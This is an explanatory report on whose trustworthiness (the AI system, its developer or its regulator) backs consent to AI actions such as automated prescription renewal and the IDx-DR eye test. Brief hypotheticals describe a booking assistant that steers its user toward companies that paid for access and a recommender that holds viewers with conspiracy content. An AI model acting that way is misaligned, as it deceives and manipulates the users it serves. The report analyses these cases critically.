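# Whose trustworthiness backs authorization of an AI action: the system, its developer or its regulator

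## Consent that rests on trust, and the three parties it can rest on

People regularly authorize AI actions whose merits they cannot judge. For example, an AI system asks a woman about side effects and other medicines, reads her record and offers to renew her blood-pressure prescription. The US state of Utah has piloted this kind of service. The woman cannot tell whether the dose is still right, or whether the system would notice if it were wrong. She agrees anyway because she trusts the system, the company that made it, or the state that lets it operate.

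Authorization is an act by which a person or body makes permissible an action that would otherwise wrong them or lie outside the actor's powers. For the renewal, the state must authorize the system to do what the law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians, and the patient must authorize it to act in her case. Consent is authorization by the person whom the action affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a person always consents to an action under a certain description. That description helps to fix the scope of the authorization, meaning the range of actions it covers. For example, it might cover the same tablet at the same dose but not a switch to another drug.

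Consent is trust-based when the consenter gives it because she trusts someone or something, rather than because she has weighed the relevant information herself. Trust differs from both reliance and confidence. Reliance is acting on a prediction of how something will behave, without expectations about its motives or commitments, as one relies on an alarm clock. Confidence is reliance backed by outside rules and sanctions, such as licensing or liability. A passenger may get into a taxi without trusting the driver's character, because a reckless driver would lose his licence. Trust adds an expectation that the other party is committed to doing what one depends on it for and would do it unwatched. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can meet that expectation, so "trusting the system" may just mean relying on it.

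A person has warrant for relying on a party in a given matter when the evidence available to her gives her good reasons to do so. She can have warrant even if the party is untrustworthy, since a competent fraudster can give her good evidence of being trustworthy. A backer is a party whose trustworthiness supplies warrant for an authorization. The patient has three possible backers: the system, its developer (the company that builds or trains it) and an oversight institution, which may be a regulator, a licensing board, an auditor or an outside evaluator. If a different company puts the system into use, that company is the deployer.

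### Whether trust is a worse basis than information

Informed consent replaced an older medical ethos in which patients left decisions to the physician. By the usual standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, consent is informed when the patient has received full disclosure, understands all of it and agrees on that basis. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2021) cites studies in which trial participants had a variable and often poor understanding of the risks, or of the fact that a treatment was experimental. By that standard, the participants who lacked this understanding did not validly consent.

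*Exploring the Decision-Making Process of People Living with HIV* (Feijoo-Cid, Arreciado Marañón and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eleven people enrolled in drug trials in Argentina. The consent forms at the clinic ran from two pages to more than thirty, and most participants found parts of them hard to follow. Five of the eleven agreed on the spot. They trusted the doctor, the institution or the trial system, and one said that given the institution's reputation he would take whatever new medicine it decided to try. The study shows that patients already spread their trust over several parties, but it cannot show how common such trust is, because doctors helped to recruit the interviewees and nobody who had refused a trial took part.

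In 2017 the philosophers Nana Kongsholm and Klemens Kappel asked in the journal *Bioethics* whether consent based on trust is morally inferior to consent based on information. They tested it against four values that consent is meant to protect: autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. They concluded, in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor*, that "under appropriate conditions" trust can realize all four at least as well as information can. One of these conditions is that the trusted party has proven trustworthy. Because the claim is comparative, an objection that applies equally to informed consent does not refute it.

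Their argument about autonomy rests on parity between cases. People often accept a proposal because they trust whoever makes it, even when their own well-being is at stake, and in proper circumstances nobody calls them imprudent or irresponsible. On this argument, joining a medical study shares the relevant features of these cases and should be judged the same way, so joining on trust is no less prudent than joining on information.

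The premise that the features are the same is weak, as Matthew Cote, a physician, pointed out in a comment on *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, Pär Segerdahl's blog post about the article. A patient in treatment can trust her doctor to seek her good, but a researcher does not know whether the experimental drug will help or harm her, and needs participants to finish the study. Given Cote's objection, she cannot rely on the researcher to put her good first, though she can still trust him to be honest about the uncertainty. The objection also applies to the prescription, because even though renewal is treatment, a developer that earns money when patients agree has an interest in their answer.

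It can also be prudent to let someone else decide, even though doing so is not deciding for oneself. How much this matters depends on what gives consent its force. Kaaya (2025), in *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science*, contrasts two accounts. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp hold that the force comes from the consenter's state of mind, so she must act intentionally, with substantial understanding and free of controlling influence. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer hold that it comes from the fairness of the transaction, including whether the disclosures were accurate and accessible. Consent based on trust fails the first account when the consenter understands too little, but it can satisfy the second. Kaaya prefers the second because the first would rule out many practices that seem plainly acceptable.

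Even so, a person may not be able to leave everything to someone else. Tom Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, allows that someone who receives a proper disclosure and chooses not to read it can take responsibility for her ignorance. So can someone who tries to understand and fails, if she grasps roughly how large the risks are. But he does not extend this to ignorance of major risks and alternatives. In his example, a medic who shares no language with a trapped refugee gets a thumbs-up for pulling him free. The refugee does not know that the move carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis, or that he could wait for engineers, and Dougherty concludes that the gesture is not valid consent. Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, disagrees about what understanding requires. People who delegate a task often know little about how the other will do it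 and rely on trust, and he argues that the other's trustworthiness can itself be the information that valid consent needs. Whichever view is right, a developer can tell the patient in two sentences how often renewals go wrong and that she could see a doctor, so it has no excuse for relying on her trust instead.

Feijoo-Cid and colleagues found no conflict in principle between trust and the four values, but they warned that the doctor's standing may make patients feel pressured to take part, which would make their consent less voluntary. One newly diagnosed man told them that for someone who needs treatment there is no decision to make. The pressure persisted even though the clinic told patients that refusing would not affect their care. Neither trust nor information can make consent voluntary where no alternative exists. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*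 argues that consent to an AI system in public services is meaningless if the authority offers no way to avoid the system. A patient with no doctor within reach is in much the same position.

Trusting people may be easier to manipulate because they are less guarded, but people who read everything before consenting still depend on whoever wrote it. In a survey of doctors across Japan, *An Exploratory Study on Information Manipulation by Doctors*, more than 60 percent of respondents said that they had manipulated information when explaining a treatment for consent, and that doing so was necessary and ethically acceptable. Segerdahl observes that participants would hardly believe the information if they did not trust the researcher, so he treats trust and information as two dimensions of one consent. This supports Kongsholm and Kappel's comparison but weakens the contrast between trust and information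 on which it rests. It also leaves open which influences on a trusting person are acceptable. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* offers a test for medical professionals: the influence must be one that the patient would not be justified in resenting if she discovered it, and it must not abuse the professional's superior power.

Exploitation is the argument's weakest point, and Kongsholm's own fieldwork provides a hard case. She interviewed people in rural Pakistan who had given DNA to research. Some of them, she told ScienceNordic in *Patients in Pakistan donate DNA to European research*, believed that their samples would produce treatments for their sick children, or even that the children would go abroad for a cure. Sheikh and Hoeyer, who compared donors in Pakistan and Denmark, concluded that trusting the same laboratory means something different in each country because people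 have different things at stake. In her thesis, *Beyond "Good Governance"* (2017), Kongsholm holds both that trust protects autonomy at least as well as information does and that social and cultural circumstances can leave people open to exploitation. The two claims are compatible only because "appropriate conditions" excludes cases like these, where donors needed a false belief corrected and plain information would have corrected it.

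*All you Need is Trust?*, a paper on genomic research in Sri Lanka, found that some participants knew they did not fully understand the study and consented anyway. Others were mistaken, without knowing it, about how it would benefit them. Only a person who knows what she is leaving to others can ask whether they deserve that trust.

### Why more disclosure does not settle it

Onora O'Neill's work on consent focuses on whether people's trust is well placed rather than on how much they trust. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill 2001) starts from the fact that consent attaches to a description. Consent does not legitimate an action if the description is false or leaves out something important. Even consent to a true description does not automatically extend to the action's consequences or its more specific features. Someone can agree to a genetic test without having agreed to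 learn bad news. People therefore consent to rather little, and adding detail does not help much because it soon exceeds what anyone has time to absorb. O'Neill argues that safeguards can add to this problem, because an elaborate regulatory scheme can look like one more thing to understand to a patient deciding whether to agree.

Her alternative has two stages. The public first consents to a system of rules and institutions, and individuals then give a limited consent to particular acts within it. The institutions supply a warrant for the particular requests. Without such a background, she writes, requests for consent may be "ethically bogus and legitimate nothing". She adds that people need simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens, and to hold those in charge to account, so that their trust is not blind. She expects people to rarely use these checks if the checks succeed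 in creating trust.

This works only partly for the prescription. The patient can check that the pharmacy hands over the tablet she agreed to, but not whether the system asked the right questions before approving the prescription. For that she has to rely on outward signs, such as a licence or a published error rate, which may be poor evidence. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* (Harvey and Laurie, 2024) examines five such proxies common in health research and proposes a way to assess and replace them. A sign is useful only to the extent that it is connected to what the patient needs to know, and the three backers can provide her with different information.

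### What each party can vouch for

The system's record is evidence of what it will do. If doctors have reviewed its past renewals, their findings bear directly on the next one. This evidence is weaker than it looks when harm is rare. If reviewers find no errors in 300 renewals, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95 percent bound at three divided by the number of cases. The record also covers only the version of the system that produced it and the kinds of patients who used it.

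The developer's honesty affects whether that record is true. A developer can leave out failures or choose easy cases, and readers can't tell from the published figure. Honesty also affects whether the developer's promises can be trusted, such as promises that a doctor will be available, that the company will keep the patient's data private, and that it will repair a fault once it learns of one. But honesty does not guarantee competence. An honest developer may report that a system is safe when nobody has tested for the failures that matter.

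An oversight institution can vouch that someone will find faults, stop the system and compensate those it has harmed. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* traces medical research's modern codes and ethics committees to attempts to restore public trust after scandals such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Such bodies mostly provide confidence, because sanctions work even on a developer with bad motives. They do little for the accuracy of any single renewal, and compensation does not undo a stroke. Their value also depends on whether their checks are independent, meaning that the results do not rest on the developer's own evidence or judgment. A regulator that reads only the developer's test report, for example, adds little assurance beyond the developer's word.

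These kinds of warrant cannot simply be added together, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the developer reports harmful errors in 0.1 percent of renewals. The patient thinks the report is 90 percent likely to be honest, and supposes that the true rate is 5 percent if it is not. She should expect a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.59 percent. That is nearly six times the reported figure, and most of it comes from her doubt about the developer. If an independent check raises her confidence that the report is honest to 99 percent, the expected rate falls to about 0.15 percent, although the system has not changed. A dependent check would leave her estimate roughly the same.

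### What becomes of the consent when a backer fails

A patient may have had good reason to trust a backer that fails. If the developer forged its safety record well enough to deceive competent inspectors, her trust was misplaced but reasonable. If she relied on an advertisement and ignored a clear warning, her trust was unreasonable, even if the system turns out to be excellent. Whether her consent was valid is a separate question, which depends less on her reasons than on how the other parties behaved.

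On Dougherty's account of disclosure, a party with a duty to help someone decide cannot use her choice to justify what it does to her if its breach of that duty explains the choice. Consent can therefore still be valid when she trusts carelessly after a fair disclosure, because her ignorance is her own doing. The case is different if the developer knows that patients believe a doctor reads every renewal when none does. The developer will then often owe them a further explanation, and if it does, staying silent breaches its duty.

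Concealing a fact can make consent void from the start. Dougherty imagines a researcher in 2000 who knows that the radioactivity in a radium enema is dangerous but gives one to a patient without mentioning it. If the patient agreed because of that silence, the researcher never had permission. By the same reasoning, a developer that hid a known fault from patients who would otherwise have refused has wronged them all, including those whose renewals went well. Hiding something that made no difference to the decision may be negligent, but it does not void the consent.

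The failure of an oversight institution is harder to classify, because the patient usually did not give consent to that institution. Dougherty accepts that coercion by a third party can invalidate consent even when the recipient of the consent could not have prevented it. It is less clear whether a third party's careless inspection can also invalidate consent. A developer that knows the approval was a mistake is in a worse position than one that wrongly believes the approval was sound, because it knows that its patients are choosing on a false basis.

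Consent can also lapse at a certain moment, leaving everything done before then authorized. Withdrawal is the clearest case. On the standard requirement, a patient who has agreed many times and then changes her mind makes the next intervention impermissible. Consent also lapses if she gave it on a condition that no longer holds. If she had agreed to renewals for as long as the state licensed the system, her permission would end on the day the licence was suspended, even if she did nothing.

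In other cases the consent stands, but the person must be told and asked again. Dougherty's companion example is a researcher in 1900 who gives the same enema and discloses every risk he knows of, but does not know that radium is dangerous. He breaches no duty, and the patient cannot complain that nondisclosure invalidated her consent. If the danger comes to light halfway through the treatment, what he has already done remains authorized, but he now knows something she needs to know to decide whether to continue. Changes of purpose raise a similar problem. *Consent as a compositional act* notes that researchers holding archived personal data are often unsure whether the old consent covers a new use.

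If the consent of the patient with the tablets lapses, the system must stop until she agrees again. If her consent stands but she must be asked again, the system may keep her supplied for a short time while the developer contacts her. This matters because stopping blood-pressure medicine abruptly can itself do harm. A developer that learns of a serious fault and keeps renewing her supply without telling her has moved from the position of the researcher in 1900 to that of the researcher in 2000.

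## Google DeepMind's account of justified trust, and the dispute over trusting machines

The patient renewing her prescription could rely on the system, its developer or its regulator, but she still needs to know what each must be like for her reliance to be justified. The fullest answer comes from Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), six researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They consider assistants that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, such as organising a birthday party and paying for the venue from the user's bank account. Highly capable assistants of this kind did not exist when they wrote, and they describe their approach as anticipatory and speculative.

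In Google DeepMind's account, justified trust is trust that is warranted. Under this account, good evidence permits a user to trust but does not oblige her to, so a patient who has excellent evidence about the renewal system and still prefers to see a doctor is not making a mistake.

### Two targets and two expectations

According to Manzini and colleagues, users can trust an assistant and they can trust its developer, and they can expect two things of each. Competence means having the skills or capabilities that the task requires. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests, and it includes both integrity (keeping to principles that she finds acceptable) and benevolence (meaning well by her). Together these give four conditions:

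| | Competence | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It can build an assistant with those capabilities | It has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant that fits them |

Two of their examples show why trust in the developer needs its own conditions. In one, a developer trains a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss medical problems, and the assistant, contrary to the developer's intent, gives advice that sounds compelling but is unsafe. In the other, a holiday-booking assistant does what its developer intended by favouring companies that have paid for privileged access to the user. A user who sees only a recommendation can't tell whether the assistant has either problem.

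Manzini and colleagues argue that a competent and aligned assistant is possible only if its developer meets the two conditions. Taken strictly, this is too strong, because a company that cares only about profit may still build a good assistant if lawsuits over a bad one would ruin the company. It is better to treat the developer's competence and motives as evidence about the assistant. If the patient knew exactly how the system would handle her next renewal, the company's motives would tell her nothing more about it. She never knows that much, so she has to rely partly on what she knows about the company.

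Tests of the system's renewals can't show whether the company will sell her medical record, so she has to trust the developer itself with her data.

### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence from three levels: the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and governance by third parties.

At the level of design, the developer researches how to keep the assistant safe, evaluates it throughout development, monitors it after release and studies how people use it. Manzini and colleagues give three reasons why these measures are not enough. First, large models sometimes gain abilities abruptly as they grow, although researchers dispute how far this happens, and some behaviours appear only when someone tries an unusual input. Second, developers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use an assistant. For example, two assistants trying to buy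 the same concert tickets may work against each other even though each serves its own user. Third, an assistant that helps with daily life collects sensitive information, and good design does not determine what the company will do with it.

Organisational practices are meant to address that last problem. A developer can publish the principles it commits to, set up internal review bodies, have teams independent of the builders test its models, and report on problems after release. Ideally, it makes claims precise enough for others to prove false. But no single developer can deal with effects on society as a whole, such as changes in employment, and safety can justify some secrecy. The field also lacks well-defined standards, so companies work out some of their practices by trial and error. More fundamentally, commercial aims compete with users' interests. Manzini and colleagues cite tobacco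 companies and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as cases of misplaced customer trust, and they note that a company can improve its reputation by signing a commitment and suffer little for breaking it.

Regulators, standards bodies, auditors, professional bodies and civil society groups can check that a company's monitoring is sound, hold the company to account and give users a way to seek redress. Without these third parties, only the developer can verify whether its assistant deserves trust. But third parties can only examine what developers build and do, and it is often hard to tell who is responsible. If one company makes the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant, the model's maker cannot anticipate every use and the assistant's maker may have no access to the model.

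Manzini and colleagues call these outside bodies "custodians of public trust" but do not list them as a third target. The reason seems to be that Manzini and colleagues want the relationship to rest on confidence rather than trust when users cannot judge a party's motives, especially when its interests may conflict with theirs. Oversight institutions supply that confidence, while the assistant and its developer do the work that the user depends on.

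However, a user who relies on a certificate also relies on whoever issued it. The two expectations apply to oversight institutions with little change. A regulator must be competent enough to find faults, and its interests must lie with the public rather than the industry. Manzini and colleagues count states among the developers of assistants and accept that states have their own national interests, so a government may oversee an assistant in whose success it has a stake. Oversight institutions count as backers in this report because their trustworthiness needs evidence as much as a developer's does.

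### Whether one level can make up for another

Manzini and colleagues say justified trust needs effective measures at all three levels. They also say that in some cases documentation can largely replace direct trust in developers, provided someone communicates it properly to the public. These claims are in tension, and which is right depends on which measures are missing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that independent doctors pick 3,000 renewals at random and find no harmful errors. The rule of thumb used for the 300 renewals now gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the error rate. That result holds even if the company is dishonest, as long as it could not tamper with the sample, so a strong independent check can make up for an untrustworthy developer. But suppose also that the 3,000 renewals took six months to accumulate, and that the company changes the system every month without telling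 anyone. Then the result never applies to the version in use, and the patient again has to rely on the company's word that its changes were harmless.

A good developer or regulator can't make up for a bad system. If the system makes harmful errors in 5 percent of renewals, an honest developer can publish the figure and a regulator can stop the service, but while the service runs, the next patient still faces a 5 percent risk.

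A capable system can also make an untrustworthy developer more dangerous. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warned that an unethical corporation or government will behave unethically more effectively with good, robust AI. For example, the better the booking assistant predicts what its user will accept, the more easily it can sell her a room at the hotel that paid for access.

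All four conditions therefore have to hold well enough, but a user does not always need separate evidence for each. The demand for all three levels is most convincing for the general assistants that Manzini and colleagues had in mind, which change often and act in untested settings. A user's trust can be warranted on less evidence when a system does one narrow task, rarely changes and makes errors that are soon noticed.

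All six authors worked for Google, which develops such assistants. The paper lists their affiliations under their names, but their statement about their own position mentions only their cultural and educational backgrounds. Their affiliation doesn't refute their argument, which readers can check for themselves, and they concede that commercial motives conflict with users' interests and call for outside oversight. It matters more for a question they leave open, how much evaluation is enough, because a company that wants to release a product may well disagree about that with the people who will use it.

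### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

By naming the assistant as a target of trust, Manzini and colleagues take a side in a philosophical dispute. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the opposing argument in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person trusting it.
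2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view AI systems can't be untrustworthy either. Applying either word to them is a category mistake, like giving a number a colour.

In his 2020 version of the argument, Mark Ryan considers whether machines could be trusted on a less demanding account of trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe the three accounts he considers. On the affective account, the trusted party has the other's interests at heart and responds to being trusted. On the normative account, the trusted party ought to do what the other trusts it to do, and deserves blame if it doesn't. Machines satisfy neither account. On the rational account, trusting only means calculating how likely the other party is to perform. A machine can satisfy this one, but Ryan thinks it describes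 reliance rather than trust, because it can't explain why people feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret but only disappointed when a car won't start. He concludes that people should speak of reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI.

Joshua Hatherley similarly argues, about medicine, that trusting someone involves judging what they ought to do, rather than just predicting what they will do as we do when we rely on them, and that an AI system cannot be held to that sort of demand. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds the practical concern that a system's makers can avoid blame if people think the system itself let them down.

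In one reply defending trust in machines, Manzini and colleagues argue that reliance presupposes predictable behaviour, whereas AI systems are often unpredictable and uncertainty is part of trust. This reply is weak because uncertainty does not turn reliance into trust. A sailor who counts on an uncertain wind is taking a risk in relying on it, but she does not trust it. Manzini and colleagues also accept that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone, so what they call trusting an assistant is close to relying on it under uncertainty.

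Andrea Ferrario and colleagues distinguish trust from mere reliance by whether the user keeps monitoring the system. A doctor who has just started using a diagnostic system keeps checking how well it performs, and on their account she begins to trust it when she is ready to rely on it without further checks. Durán and Pozzi object that reliance does not need constant monitoring either. For example, most people rely on their stairs without inspecting them each morning.

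Georg Starke and colleagues instead attribute a minimal kind of agency to machines. They borrow the example of a Berlin key, which its owner cannot remove without locking the door, so the key helps enforce the rule that residents lock up. If a key can be an agent in this minimal sense, so can an AI system. But this kind of agency does not seem enough to make anything responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

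Zanotti and colleagues more modestly treat trust in AI as a separate notion that shares a core with trust between people, and they use it to account for the values that go into a system's design and use. This avoids the category mistake, but only by giving up the claim that people can trust machines the way they trust each other.

This dispute matters less than one might expect, because a good record justifies the patient in expecting a correct renewal whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance. But the critics are right that software can't owe her an explanation or an apology if the renewal harms her, so some person or organisation has to.

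### Trusting the people behind the machine

Many of the critics conclude that trust in a machine is really trust in people. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Freiman distinguishes a strong version of the view, in which only people and institutions can be objects of trust, from a weak version, in which the technology is also an object of trust.

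Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trusting today's AI systems is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use them. In Philip Nickel's subtler view, a doctor who uses an AI system to estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery gives it some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should. Nickel holds that its designers are obliged to make sure that it does, and that she trusts them through the system.

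The best argument for this approach is that it keeps responsibility with someone who can bear it. Bryson observes that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet people still hold them to account, often by keeping logs of who did what and why. Carmakers must answer for accidents involving the autonomous cars they build, and she thinks the same should apply to software companies.

Durán and Pozzi reply that many AI systems learn and adapt, so their engineers may be unable to foresee a misdiagnosis that a patient experiences as a breach of trust. That is true, but engineers can still answer for what they controlled, such as which tests they ran, what limits they set and whether they monitored the system after release.

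A more serious problem is that trust in an AI developer may not justify trust in its system. Because civil engineering is mature, a competent and honest builder nearly always produces a safe bridge, so the builder's trustworthiness is strong evidence that the bridge is safe. A competent and honest AI developer, however, may still release a system with faults that nobody yet knows how to find. Tracing trust back to the makers is therefore more useful for deciding who should answer for a failure than for predicting whether one will happen.

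### Trustworthiness as doing what a machine is for

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, aim to show that machines can have obligations without having minds. In their view, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. Likewise, a heart that fails to beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning because its function is to pump blood, and we can say this without assuming that the heart intends anything.

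Artefacts can have two kinds of function. A design function is what the designer intended the artefact to do. An etiological function is something earlier artefacts of the same kind did that benefited people, which helps explain why such artefacts still exist. Cutting is both kinds of function for a knife, since its maker meant it to cut and knives have long been useful for cutting.

A system's design function can conflict with its etiological function. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as its designer planned, but it is clearly less trustworthy than a system that can recognise them. Simion and Kelp explain this by holding that the etiological function overrides the design function in such cases. Diagnostic systems exist because they find tumours, and a developer can't change that function by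 designing one to do less.

The same idea explains why different systems need different qualities. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, because most of them would understand little from an explanation.

It is hard to say which functions count toward trustworthiness. A developer might tune a video recommender to keep people watching, and such systems persist because they succeed at this and the company profits. If every function counts, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy even when it holds viewers' attention with conspiracy theories.

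One could restrict the account to systems whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as a diagnostic system that identifies tumours. That would exclude the recommender, but also a good system for writing code, because people value code for being useful and not for representing anything. The account would then deny trustworthiness to most AI systems, including many that seem to deserve it.

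A defender could answer that a function counts only if it has benefited the people who rely on the system. Simion and Kelp's examples fit this, since knives benefited the people who cut with them. The code-writing system would pass, and the recommender would fail if watching left its viewers worse off. But someone would then have to judge what is in users' interests, which brings back Manzini and colleagues' alignment condition.

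The first system of its kind has no history, so its only function is the one its developer gave it. Nothing in the account stops the developer from choosing a function that is easy to fulfil.

### Trusting the organisation around the machine

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, criticize existing accounts for either restricting trustworthiness to full agents or reducing it to reliability. They widen what is being trusted by treating AI as a complex system embedded in a larger institution, and they apply a model of trust in institutions to it. On their account, such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both.

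Google DeepMind's account covers only systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment. Prescription renewal seems to fit. Suppose the patient has become pregnant and her tablets are unsafe in pregnancy. On this account, justified trust depends on whether the whole arrangement, including the software, the doctors who review doubtful cases and the staff who handle complaints, would respond to that fact. Software that drives a car falls outside the account unless it also decides who qualifies for something.

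The approach has the advantage of including the deployer. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their division between assistants and developers simplifies a supply chain in which several companies may each be a target of trust. The approach also allows people in the organisation to respond to reasons that the software cannot grasp. But a patient seeking redress needs to know which part failed, and a verdict on the whole arrangement does not identify it.

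The requirement of public evidence is also questionable. Under it, a hospital that uses AI very well but publishes nothing would count as untrustworthy. It seems more accurate to say that its patients lack justification for relying on it.

Durán and Pozzi conclude from their survey that researchers should deal thoroughly with reliability before asking whether moral trust in AI is possible. They compare two ways of establishing reliability, one of which is transparency, which means revealing how an algorithm reaches its results. In practice this often involves a second algorithm that interprets the first, and then someone has to show that the second is reliable too.

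The other is computational reliabilism, which looks for indicators of reliability in an algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it and the scrutiny it has received, without examining its internal workings. This approach tolerates occasional errors, so a system can still count as reliable after telling a patient with cancer that she is healthy. Assessors may also give too much weight to the few indicators available when others are missing.

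It makes sense to put reliability first, but reliability cannot be fully separated from trust in institutions. Durán and Pozzi illustrate scientific scrutiny with the example of new drugs, which authorised bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration must test independently. Anyone who judges a system reliable on that kind of evidence is also relying on the bodies that produce it. Durán and Pozzi leave trust in institutions for further research.

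### When agents deal with other organisations' agents

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when organisations' AI agents deal with each other. The August 2026 report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, concerns trust between the organisations that the agents act for. The basis for this trust depends on the minimum governance that the agents share.

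When one organisation governs every agent, trust rests on provenance. The organisation sets the agents' goals and permissions and controls the environment they operate in.

When several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, a shared framework mediates trust between them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common rules. Each organisation still governs only its own agents. By default, it can't inspect another organisation's agents or logs, and it can't reverse a completed transaction without the other organisation's cooperation or a legal process.

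On the open internet there may be no common framework, in which case organisations start from distrust and contain and verify every interaction. The report describes trust there as "verified or absent". An agent's good behaviour so far is not enough. Another problem is whether anyone can check an agent without its maker's help.

A single prescription service could operate in all three settings. Inside a clinic that runs every agent, it could rely on provenance. If it sent prescriptions to a pharmacy chain's agent under a joint agreement, the clinic would depend on that agreement and the systems that enforce it. If a patient's personal assistant contacted the service from an unknown source, the service would have to verify who sent the assistant and what it was permitted to do.

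These settings affect how much evidence anyone can offer the patient, but they do not divide up her own warrant for trust, because Reid and colleagues are describing relations between organisations. On the open internet, a clinic may not know who developed the agent it deals with or whether any institution oversees it, so evidence may be missing at two of the three levels that Manzini and colleagues ask for.

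Evidence about each agent separately may not be enough either. Reid and colleagues stress that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, because one agent's error can spread through others faster than a person can intervene. The patient could therefore receive the wrong tablets even if the four conditions held for every assistant involved.

An organisation can move its agents from one setting to another without making them more capable. A patient can therefore have less justification for trusting the same software once a clinic connects it to the open internet. Withdrawing permission is also harder there. A clinic can shut down its own agents, and the parties to a framework can agree to exclude a participant, but nobody has the standing to issue or revoke agents' identities for everyone on the open internet.

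## Diagnosis without a doctor: measured performance, official approval and what patients weigh

Errors by IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease, can go unnoticed for a long time. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina before it causes symptoms, so a patient whom the test wrongly clears has no sign that anything is wrong. Her trust has to rest on evidence from before the test, even though IDx-DR is narrower than a general assistant and rarely changes. There is a good deal of such evidence for this system.

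The test takes place in a primary care office. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and software on the developer's server decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, which here includes swelling at the centre of the retina. No doctor reads the photographs. If the software detects the condition, the office refers the patient to an eye specialist, and if not, it asks the patient to come back in twelve months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the test in April 2018. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

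### What the trial established

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye ran the test after four hours of training. A certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of retinal thickness, and three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs without seeing the software's results. The trial treated the readers' majority grade as correct. Both the software and the readers produced usable results for 819 people.

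The software detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, was 87.2 percent. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 90.7 percent, after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers had recruited. The preset goals were 85 and 82.5 percent. However, to succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. It did not have to show that the true rates exceeded the goals. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure may be somewhat below 85 percent.

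A patient with a negative result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease anyway. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of FDA's decision summary, reports that 556 of the 581 trial participants whom the software cleared did not have the disease, so about 1 in 23 did. This rate depends on how common the disease is, and about 24 percent of the trial's participants had it. If 10 percent of a clinic's patients had it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then among 1,000 patients the test would miss 13 of the 100 with the disease and clear 816 of the other 900. Fewer than 2 in 100 of those it cleared would have the disease. The test would also flag 87 people with the disease and 84 without it, so nearly half of the referrals would be unnecessary.

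The trial was largely independent of IDx, the developer, even though IDx paid for it. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began, did all the maintenance on it, and kept the company away from the software, the images and the results until the data were final. The company therefore could not adjust the software halfway through or drop unfavourable cases. A contract research organisation managed the data and monitored the sites. The paper's authors, whose listed affiliations include IDx, designed the study with advice from FDA.

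The software's sensitivity was lower in real clinics than on a laboratory dataset, where an almost identical version had reached 97 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice photographers, less selected patients and a stricter reference standard, which used photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina. If IDx had quoted only the laboratory figure, it would have been true, but the test would have missed about four times as many cases in clinics as that figure implied. The test may still do better than the usual alternative, an ophthalmologist examining the eye directly. Earlier studies put ophthalmologists' average sensitivity at 33, 34 and 73 percent against the same grading scale, though in different groups of patients.

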